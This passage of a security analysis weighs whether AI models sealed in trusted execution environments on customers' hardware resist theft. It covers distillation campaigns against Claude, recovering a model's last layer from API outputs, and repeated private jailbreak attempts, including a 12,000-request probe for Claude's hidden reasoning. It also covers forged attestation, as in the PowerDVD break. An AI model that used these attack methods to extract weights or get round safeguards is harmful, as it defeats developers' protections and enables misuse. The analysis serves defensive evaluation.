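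These students are much smaller than the models a serious competitor would train. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, and adds that a realistic attacker would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on problems and learns from its successes. Distillation gives the student a better starting point for this training, so testing it straight after distillation may understate what the attacker gained.

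### Campaigns against Claude

The best evidence that distillation works at scale is the effort AI companies put into it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The separate counts add up to 16.55 million, or about 690 exchanges per account, so volume alone would have made few of the accounts stand out.

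In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers and named seven companies, five of them with counts.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
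| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Some exchanges served purposes other than giving a student model answers to copy. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up material it had already collected, and in the earlier campaign DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. The recipient of a sealed model could use it in the same ways.

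Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. The US government supports the general account. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named six companies that had extracted billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Neither document shows how closely a student model matched its teacher, which is what the developer of a sealed model would most want to know.

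Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, arguing that the gains may fade as methods of detecting and blocking distillation improve. His argument does not extend to sealed models, because their developers have no means of detecting distillation.

### Eighteen and a half days on one server

If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges of the February account come to 16 billion tokens. A sealed model on a server that produces 10,000 tokens a second yields

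$$10{,}000 \times 86{,}400 = 864 \text{ million tokens a day}$$

and would take

$$\frac{16{,}000 \text{ million}}{864 \text{ million}} \approx 18.5 \text{ days}$$

to produce as many. That speed is plausible for an eight-GPU server and a model of moderate size, since Yin and Wang measured about 4,100 tokens a second on a single B300 in confidential mode. Matching Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take one server about 175 days. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues was far smaller. At GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, their $173.28 paid for at most 38.5 million, which this server could produce in 64 minutes.

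At the same price, 16 billion tokens from the API would cost $72,000, while 18.5 days on a $300,000 server that lasts four years costs about $3,800. For a company that trains large models, avoiding detection matters more than saving money. It needs no stolen credit cards or false identities, and it has no account that the provider could close partway through.

The recipient may run short of new prompts. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes attackers by two budgets, the number of queries they can make and the number of distinct prompts they have. A sealed model allows almost unlimited queries but doesn't supply more prompts, and a student model learns less from repeated prompts than from new ones. This is probably a weak obstacle, because one public collection, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million problems, and a capable model can write more.

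### Recovering weights through the interface

In their survey of model services, Zhou and colleagues list theft of weights through an API as a known attack. In the best-known case, from 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20.

A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. If an attacker collects the scores from many prompts as the columns of a matrix $Z$, then

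$$Z = WH$$

where $H$ holds the internal lists. Every column of $Z$ is a mixture of the same $d$ columns of $W$. The attacker can therefore find $d$ by counting how many columns of $Z$ are independent, and can recover $W$ up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix.

The method recovers only the last layer. In a model with 400 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $d = 10{,}000$, that layer has a billion weights, or 0.25% of the total. OpenAI and Google also changed their APIs in response, mainly to stop customers from combining reported probabilities with a setting that shifts them. The developer of a sealed model can block this combination too, but has to check that the inference server in its image doesn't offer both options. Otherwise the recipient could make the necessary queries without anyone noticing.

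### Searching for a jailbreak in private

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should refuse. Attackers get more of these answers the more often they try. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, that chance is about 1% after 10 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never succeed. But in 2024 John Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, for 89% of their test requests, using up to 10,000 attempts at each. A sealed model that gives 20 answers a second would answer 10,000 attempts in just over eight minutes.

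Anthropic describes a similar search on its own service. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic could see which techniques had worked and strengthen its defences. The developer of a sealed model wouldn't learn that the search had happened, so it wouldn't know what to repair.

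Cloud providers also rely on patterns across many exchanges to detect misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud became visible only across accounts and messages. In Anthropic's biology cases, classifiers, smaller models that screen prompts and answers, blocked work on enhancing dangerous viruses so reliably that one researcher had to use the company's weakest models. However, they let through work on new toxins that could serve as medicines or weapons, because a classifier can't determine a user's intent. Anthropic concluded that safe access in this field also requires checking the user's identity and institution and keeping data that lets it identify misuse.

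The developer of a sealed model can carry out the first of these checks well because it knows which organisation has the server, but it doesn't know who is using the model. In another of Anthropic's cases, an account used to produce a grant application for poxvirus research belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A recipient could resell access to a sealed model in the same way, with even less risk of discovery.

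Cloud monitoring also has limits. Alibaba completed 151 million exchanges while Anthropic was looking for this kind of activity, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. Monitoring raises an attacker's costs and gives the provider a chance to respond. A developer worried about a competitor may be able to tolerate losing some answers this way. The loss is harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a single answer may be enough to do the damage.

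### Filters and limits inside the TEE

The developer can include classifiers in the attested image, and the recipient can't remove them without failing attestation. The classifiers needn't send anything out of the TEE, so the recipient keeps its privacy, but they use extra computing power and mistakenly refuse some requests. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its first "constitutional classifiers" increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a hospital that asks 10,000 questions a day would get 38 more refusals. The extra computing would also be far more than the 3% overhead of confidential mode on well-adapted software.

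Strong filters discourage attackers. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models with weaker safeguards. A recipient with only one sealed model to attack has more reason to persist, and can test the classifier as often as it likes.

A classifier inside the TEE could also look for patterns over time. Detection would be easier in one respect than it is for a cloud provider, because all of the server's prompts pass through the classifier instead of being spread over thousands of accounts. But a bank that summarises a million contracts may produce much the same traffic as a company that is distilling the model. If the software locks the model whenever it flags possible distillation, the bank loses its service and the developer can't examine the prompts to check for a false alarm. The software would also need to keep a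 record of past traffic, and a recipient who can roll back its saved state can erase that record.

Rate limits have a similar difficulty. At a limit of one million tokens a day, collecting the 16 billion tokens would take almost 44 years. But a hospital whose 2,000 staff each ask 50 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, needs 100 million tokens a day. If it used that allowance for distillation instead, it would collect the 16 billion tokens in 160 days. A limit low enough to prevent distillation would also prevent the cheap, high-volume use that made the customer want a sealed model.

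Withholding token probabilities costs most recipients little, although some use them to judge how confident the model is. It does slow a student's training. Someone could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but to estimate a 10% probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.01^2} = 900$$

samples, and that covers only one position in one answer. Text-only distillation still works.

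### Answers that teach badly

Researchers have tried to make a model's answers useful to readers but not for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the model chooses each token, and *DOGe* (2025) retrains the model's output layer. Both report that students trained on the resulting answers perform worse. Either change could be built into a sealed model without exposing any of the recipient's data.

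Simpler changes to a model's answers do badly as defences in tests. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) distilled a teacher model with 14 billion weights into a student with 7 billion, using 10,000 prompts and nine versions of the usual defences. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers had no consistent effect. Replacing 30% of them with plausible wrong ones slightly lowered the student's conversation score, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, and did not make it worse at programming. Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, which was to reduce the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but it did not affect programming.

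Even that result is less encouraging than it looks. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 71.2% on the same maths problems without extra training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their scoring may have differed, but Jiang's student may have learned no maths from its teacher even without the defence. In that case, removing the reasoning damaged a skill the student already had, which an attacker would notice and could avoid. Zhang and colleagues also found a way to use answers whose reasoning is missing. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that defences fail once the student is trained with reinforcement learning, and that summaries of reasoning leak useful information whatever the size of the model.

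These measures affect honest recipients differently. A hospital cannot accept wrong answers. American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers only for suspected distillers, but this requires someone to identify the suspects. Hidden reasoning is easier to accept, although a doctor or an auditor may need to check how the model reached its conclusion. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing the full reasoning to authorised users and an edited version to everyone else. With a sealed model, the developer would have to trust either the whole organisation or none of it, unless the image could identify individual users. The same paper suggests that protection against distillation may also need access control and behavioural monitoring, but a developer who delivers a sealed model gives up the monitoring.

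A developer could instead try to prove distillation afterwards by using watermarks. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, and each recipient's image could produce a different one. If a student model inherited the pattern, the developer could identify the recipient responsible. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody knows whether watermarks survive reconstruction and further training. The recipient would also have to accept that outsiders with the detection key could trace its published text back to it.

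### Logs that nobody can open alone

The developer and recipient could agree to keep a record of every exchange, encrypted inside the TEE, and to open it only in defined circumstances. The record would need little storage, since 864 million tokens a day, at about four bytes each, take up about 3.5 gigabytes.

Deciding who holds the keys is harder. The developer, the recipient and an independent auditor could each hold a share of the decryption key. If opening the log requires all three shares, a guilty recipient can block it by withholding its own. If any two are enough, the developer and the auditor can read the recipient's documents without its consent, and a government with power over both can force them to. That would be an exception to NVIDIA's promise that the customer controls what is logged, and a law firm or a defence ministry might reject the arrangement.

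The recipient also controls the disk that holds the log. To keep the recipient from deleting it, the TEE could send a hash of the log to the developer at each lease renewal and stop running the model if the file no longer matched. Any investigation would still happen after the answers had left the machine. The threat of an investigation should deter a company with contracts and assets to lose, but not an intelligence agency.

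A milder version would report only totals at each renewal, such as the number of tokens produced and the number of prompts the classifier flagged. Totals reveal much less about the recipient's work, but they can still expose unusual use. If a bank licensed the model for 200 employees and ran it at full speed every night, it would have to explain the high token count. This looks like the best compromise for most commercial customers, provided they agree to it before the model arrives.

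### Sealed and open weights compared

Further training can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen examples, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding that Gomes cites. A sealed model keeps its safeguards even without logs, so the recipient has to get past the refusals and classifiers each time it wants a forbidden answer.

Distillation weakens this advantage, because the student's weights belong to whoever trained it. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. It also found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, a classifier that blocks every question about pathogens doesn't stop the recipient from building a model that can answer some of them. Sealing still protects whatever abilities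 the teacher has beyond the student's, but no published experiment has measured that gap for a large student and a leading teacher.

### DistilLock and distillation by permission

Gomes lists TEE protection of the weights as a remedy for both extraction and distillation, citing the DistilLock work by Mohanty and colleagues. But a TEE alone doesn't prevent distillation from the model's answers. DistilLock allows distillation, but only when the TEE authorizes it.

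It is meant for a customer who wants to train a small model for one task without uploading private data. The developer shuffles the teacher's weights with a secret permutation, much as TransLinkGuard does. An ordinary GPU runs the teacher, which gives correct token probabilities only if an enclave on the same device applies the matching shuffle to each input. Otherwise the outputs are random and the student can't learn from them. The enclave does less than 1.2% of the arithmetic.

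Mohanty and colleagues used teachers with 8 billion and 1.5 billion weights and students with 1 billion and 0.5 billion. Students trained with permission improved, while the performance of those trained without it collapsed. In a separate test, an attacker who started from the shuffled weights reached on average 0.98 times the accuracy of one who started from random weights, compared with 1.69 times for an attacker with the real weights.

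That test is too easy, because the attacker used the shuffled weights without trying to unshuffle them. The Collapse attack used a public model to undo TransLinkGuard's shuffle, and DistilLock probably has the same weakness, although Mohanty and colleagues argue that guessing the permutation is practically impossible.

A server with GPU confidential mode wouldn't need the shuffle, because the teacher and the student could both stay inside the TEE during training. Only the finished student would leave. The developer could use the attested image to fix the student's size and the number of training examples, and could charge for each run. An honest hospital would get a better student than it could train from text alone, without showing anyone its records. Once the student leaves the TEE, it is an ordinary file that the hospital can copy or retrain, so a developer would probably allow this only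 for students too small to compete with its own products.

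## What deployed systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories, but companies have also sold protected films and AI models to customers who hold the hardware. Films have the longer record.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

An Ultra HD Blu-ray disc holds an encrypted film. The viewer owns the disc and the player, but the studio wants the viewer to watch the film without being able to copy it. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (Brinkmann, 2022) explains that the Blu-ray Disc Association allowed playback on PCs only if the processor and the motherboard's firmware supported SGX. The association also required an encrypted connection to the screen. According to *Full AACSess*, a 2023 conference talk, viewers needed Windows 10, a 7th to 10th generation Intel processor, and CyberLink's PowerDVD. The decryption code ran only inside an SGX enclave.

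PowerDVD was one of two commercial products that van Schaik and colleagues examined in their SGX.Fail study. The attack on it went through attestation:

1. The researchers used a side channel to extract an attestation key from an SGX processor they owned.
2. They used that key to sign evidence for an enclave that didn't exist.
3. PowerDVD's protected code accepted the evidence and ran where they could read it, along with its keys.
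4. They used what they had learned to decrypt a disc without PowerDVD.

A recipient could use a forged attestation to steal a sealed model in much the same way. The attack on PowerDVD, a product on general sale, needed no interposer.

Van Schaik and colleagues blamed slow firmware updates, which left CyberLink to either turn away customers whose PCs had known flaws or keep serving them. They concluded that such choices had weakened security. The blockchain Secret Network, which they also studied, faced the same choice. In 2022 they extracted its master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began.

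Keys for dozens of Ultra HD films were circulating online by the end of 2017, well before this. Whoever released them didn't explain how they got the keys, and may have attacked a disc drive or a stand-alone player rather than SGX. The enclave kept PowerDVD's code secret for years, but that did little to protect films that people could copy another way.

The film industry can revoke a compromised player by leaving its keys off new discs, but the player can still open every disc already sold. Similarly, after a break-in, the developer of a sealed model can withhold its next model from the recipient but can't recover the last one.

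### What happened to the buyers

Intel then removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. Customers who had bought discs, a suitable drive and a licensed player could not play their films on a new Intel PC.

CyberLink advised customers to keep their old processors, stay on Windows 10 and avoid updating some of Intel's drivers. Honest customers therefore had a reason not to install updates, even though the protection system depends on prompt updating.

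Recipients of sealed models could face the same problem when a chip vendor retires a TEE, because the developer may prefer to sell a newer model rather than approve the old one for new hardware. A recipient who expects to use a model for longer than its server lasts should have a contract that requires the developer to move the model to new hardware.

Blu-ray is a pessimistic comparison in some ways, since a developer with 50 recipients can insist on updates, while CyberLink had to support a very large number of home PCs. But a leading AI model is worth much more than a film, so it could attract better-funded attackers than the hobbyists and academics who broke the Blu-ray system.

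Microsoft's Xbox One console had a better record, withstanding game pirates for more than a decade after its launch in 2013. Its designers treated the owner as an adversary from the start and tried to make physical attacks cost more than the games they would unlock. Microsoft controlled the whole machine and could design the processor around this threat, whereas the developer of a sealed model has to use server chips whose makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against.

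### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software that runs outside Google's data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version is fully disconnected and runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software.

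In April 2026 Google released its latest Gemini Flash models in preview to connected customers, on servers with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Air-gapped customers already had access to Gemini, and both groups can also run open models. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so a leak would probably harm Google less than a leak of its most capable model.

In 2025, Google and NVIDIA had described the role of confidential computing in the product, which Sambi doesn't mention. Google said the product supported Intel TDX on the CPU and NVIDIA's confidential mode on the GPU. According to NVIDIA, this would keep customers' prompts private and let the model's owner guard against unauthorised access and tampering. That protection for the owner makes this a sealed model, and probably the most prominent one on sale.

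*Google NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion* reports that in April 2026 Google announced its first confidential computing service for Blackwell GPUs, and that Gemini could run in it. The service provides little evidence about sealed delivery because it runs in Google's own cloud, where Google still controls who can reach the machines.

The software for customers' premises includes a gateway that directs each request to a model, sets priorities between applications and logs every call. The customer's auditors can use these logs. Google would need the same kind of record to detect distillation, but an air-gapped machine can't send it to them. The gateway's quotas are meant to reserve enough capacity for important applications, not to limit how much a customer can extract from the model.

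One customer in Google's announcement is Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Its chief executive says it runs Gemini locally to predict equipment failures and check quality in manufacturing. Samsung also makes memory chips, including high-bandwidth memory, so the group has much of the equipment and skill of a laboratory attacker. But it also has a large business to protect and strong reasons to honour its contract, which is presumably why Google is comfortable with the arrangement. Google's decision is evidence that it trusts customers like Samsung, and only indirect evidence about the security of the chips that protect the model.

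Google may not always choose the end customer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* cover partners and resellers who supply the product to others, so a reseller's customer could hold the hardware while Google's contract is with the reseller.

Google also offers a smaller air-gapped appliance for use outside data centres. It weighs about 45 kilograms, and two people can carry it. Google Cloud warns that it may travel on vehicles and run in an uncontrolled environment. An eight-GPU server weighs about three times as much, so the appliance is unlikely to run a large model. But it shows that customers such as armed forces want computers in places where an adversary who has no agreement with the developer might capture them.

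### Cirrascale and the model that vanishes

Cirrascale, an American company that rents out GPU servers, began offering Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud in April 2026. VentureBeat's report, *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), describes an appliance that Dell makes and Google certifies, with eight NVIDIA GPUs and confidential computing. According to the headline, the model disappears when the server is unplugged.

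Any sealed model loses its decrypted copy of the weights when the power goes off. The encrypted weights presumably stay on the disk, since otherwise someone would have to copy them back after every power cut. Security depends on how the appliance gets permission to decrypt them again.

An air-gapped appliance has to store the key itself, perhaps in a security module, unless someone brings it a reply from the key broker at every restart. If it stores the key, cutting the power stops the model only until someone restores it. A thief who took the whole server would also have the key, locked inside, and unlimited time to attack it. The appliance would also keep accepting firmware that AMD or Intel had since declared unsafe until someone visited to update its release policy.

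On its product page, Cirrascale neither repeats the claim about power nor promises that tampering will disable the machine. A developer relying on a tamper response would need to know whether the sensors cover the memory sockets as well as the lid, whether they keep working when the server is unplugged, and whether a restart can clear the alarm. A switch that only turns the server off when someone opens the case would protect a running model, but it wouldn't stop the recipient from using a forged attestation to obtain the model's key later.

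Cirrascale's descriptions also don't make it entirely clear where the server is. On its product page, Cirrascale promises both a model that runs inside the customer's environment and one that runs inside Cirrascale's infrastructure. In its press release, Cirrascale (2026) says customers can run Gemini "within their own infrastructure in Cirrascale data centers". Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reports that customers can choose their own premises or Cirrascale's data centres, with or without a connection.

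The server's location matters a great deal for the security of the weights. In Cirrascale's data centre, the customer can't open the server unsupervised, which adds to the protection the chips provide. On the customer's premises, the weights depend on the chips alone unless the appliance has effective tamper protection. A year without a leak from provider-run data centres would therefore be weak evidence that weights are safe on customers' premises.

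### Confidential Bare Metal

NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, launched on 21 October 2026, gives the developer a whole server instead of a virtual machine on someone else's server. NVIDIA also offers versions for virtual machines and Kubernetes containers, and it treats the infrastructure provider as untrusted.

If the developer takes over the whole server, the recipient no longer runs a hypervisor on it, which many of the attacks on AMD's processors used. But the owner of the building still has physical access to the hardware, and might tamper with the motherboard's firmware before the developer's software starts, as in the Fabricked attack, so the developer has to check that firmware too.

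This version suits a developer that wants to expand into other companies' data centres better than one that wants to hand over a model and leave. According to NVIDIA, the developer runs the environment itself, which normally requires a connection and staff. The arrangement is closer to a private branch of the developer's cloud, located in the recipient's building. The developer has better control over revocation and updates, but the arrangement won't satisfy a customer who insists on an air gap.

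Sina reports that NVIDIA has also extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. The NVL72 uses NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs rather than Intel's or AMD's, so a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP wouldn't affect it, but the developer would depend on NVIDIA for both the CPU and the GPU. Grace's memory is soldered in place, which makes an interposer harder to fit. Sina's report lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as protections, but not memory encryption, so a developer should ask about it before placing a rack in a hostile building.

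The named adopters are mostly cloud companies. Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks, and Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its hosted service, Model Vault. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing more generally, while Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will sell certified servers. These companies have built the supply chain for sealed models, but running a model at a cloud provider with a reputation to protect tests its security much less than giving it to a recipient who wants the weights.

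NVIDIA gives two examples that are closer to sealed delivery. The speech-recognition company Deepgram works with Fortanix to keep its model's weights encrypted on regulated customers' premises. Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, protect proprietary weights on Blackwell GPUs in Dell's on-premises systems. NVIDIA describes these companies as users of its confidential computing in general, so they may not use the bare-metal version.

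Fortanix (2025) announced its on-premises platform with NVIDIA on 27 October 2025. The platform combines attestation of the CPU and GPU with a hardware security module that controls the release of keys. The next day, AMD and Intel said that the TEE.fail attack was out of scope. The security module protects stored keys well, but it would still release a key in response to a forged attestation report like those TEE.fail produced for Intel machines.

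### Model Vault and the opposite adversary

Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated copy of a Cohere model in a confidential virtual machine with GPUs in confidential mode. The service is designed to stop both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading the customer's data. The customer never holds the hardware, so the service is not a test of whether a customer could steal the weights.

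Cohere's commercial service is still partial evidence, because it uses the same Intel, AMD and NVIDIA technology. Kerner reports that Cohere charges nothing extra for it. This fits the measurements in which well-adapted software lost only a few per cent of its speed, although Cohere might also be absorbing a larger cost to attract customers.

Manoj Govindassamy of Cohere told Kerner that every inference returns an attestation report and that even the processor's registers are protected. Two months later, the Skyfall paper described an attack on the registers of an AMD test machine. Customers who relied on the general promise of protected registers would have had to check which processor they were using and which fixes it had, though the paper doesn't show that anyone could have read Model Vault's data.

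Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models, so outside auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. For a sealed model, auditors would have to check different things, such as whether a customer's prompt could make the software reveal a key. Cohere has also registered the approved measurements with an Intel service, which compares them with those of each virtual machine as it starts. Kerner found it unclear whether the full verification happens at every request or only at startup.

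### Comparing the arrangements

These products differ most in who can access the machine. Some entries in the table follow from a product's design rather than from a promise by its maker.

| System | Hardware owner | Who can touch it | Works offline? | How access ends | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs | Viewer | Viewer | Yes, for most discs | New discs exclude a compromised player | Independent researchers broke it |
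| Gemini, air-gapped | Google supplies it | People at the customer's site | Yes | Built-in expiry or a visit, since no remote command can arrive | US authorisation for classified data |
| Gemini, connected | Customer | Customer | Needs a connection for Google's management | Google can stop updates or keys | None named by Sambi |
| Gemini from Cirrascale | Depends on the contract | Cirrascale or the customer, depending on the site | Yes, in the air-gapped version | Depends on what a restart requires | None named on Cirrascale's product page |
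| Confidential Bare Metal | Cloud provider or enterprise | The owner's technicians | Depends on the developer's key broker | Developer shuts down its software or refuses a key | NVIDIA tells customers to review their own systems |
| Model Vault | Cloud provider | The provider's technicians | No | Cohere ends the service | Cohere plans to open its code to auditors |

The US government approved the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud for secret and top-secret work. This required checking that the system protects the government's data, but the government had no reason to check whether it protects Google's weights from the government.

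OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest isn't in the table because it is a standard for building such products.

### Leaks from trusted customers

Past releases of readable weights to selected recipients give some idea of how well trust works without hardware protection. In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

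Sealing would probably have prevented both leaks. The people responsible seem to have copied and shared files they could already read, and nothing suggests that they would have bought an interposer or forged an attestation. The strongest practical argument for the technology is that it stops careless or resentful employees from leaking a copy of the model, since even an honest customer may have thousands of employees.

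Both leaks became known because someone published the weights. A competitor or an intelligence agency would more likely use stolen weights in secret. The developer might suspect theft if a rival's model behaved unusually like its own, but distillation could produce the same resemblance. Public reports therefore miss most thefts in which the weights are kept secret.

The absence of a reported theft should change a developer's mind very little. If there were a 30% chance that some recipient had stolen a sealed model by now, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it, silence would reduce the chance of a theft to

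$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70} \approx 0.28$$

or 28%. The starting figure is a guess, but silence would barely move any other starting figure either, as long as most thefts stay hidden.

Commercial use is better evidence that the business works than that the weights are secure. Google, Dell, Fortanix and others have found the technology practical enough to offer, and some customers prefer it to a cloud service. But sellers can choose customers who depend on future updates, have assets a court could seize and would lose more from a scandal than they would gain from the weights. The sellers' experience doesn't apply to a recipient without those incentives, or to a model so dangerous that even a single leak would be unacceptable.

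Developers could learn more by inviting attacks. Apple offers up to $1 million for serious vulnerabilities in Private Cloud Compute and gives researchers software for studying it. The developer of a sealed model could also lend several teams a complete server, with permission to open it. The server would hold a worthless model with a secret phrase hidden in its weights, and the developer would pay whoever recovered the phrase. If skilled teams tried for a year and failed, that would be far stronger evidence of security than a year without reports of a breach from paying customers.
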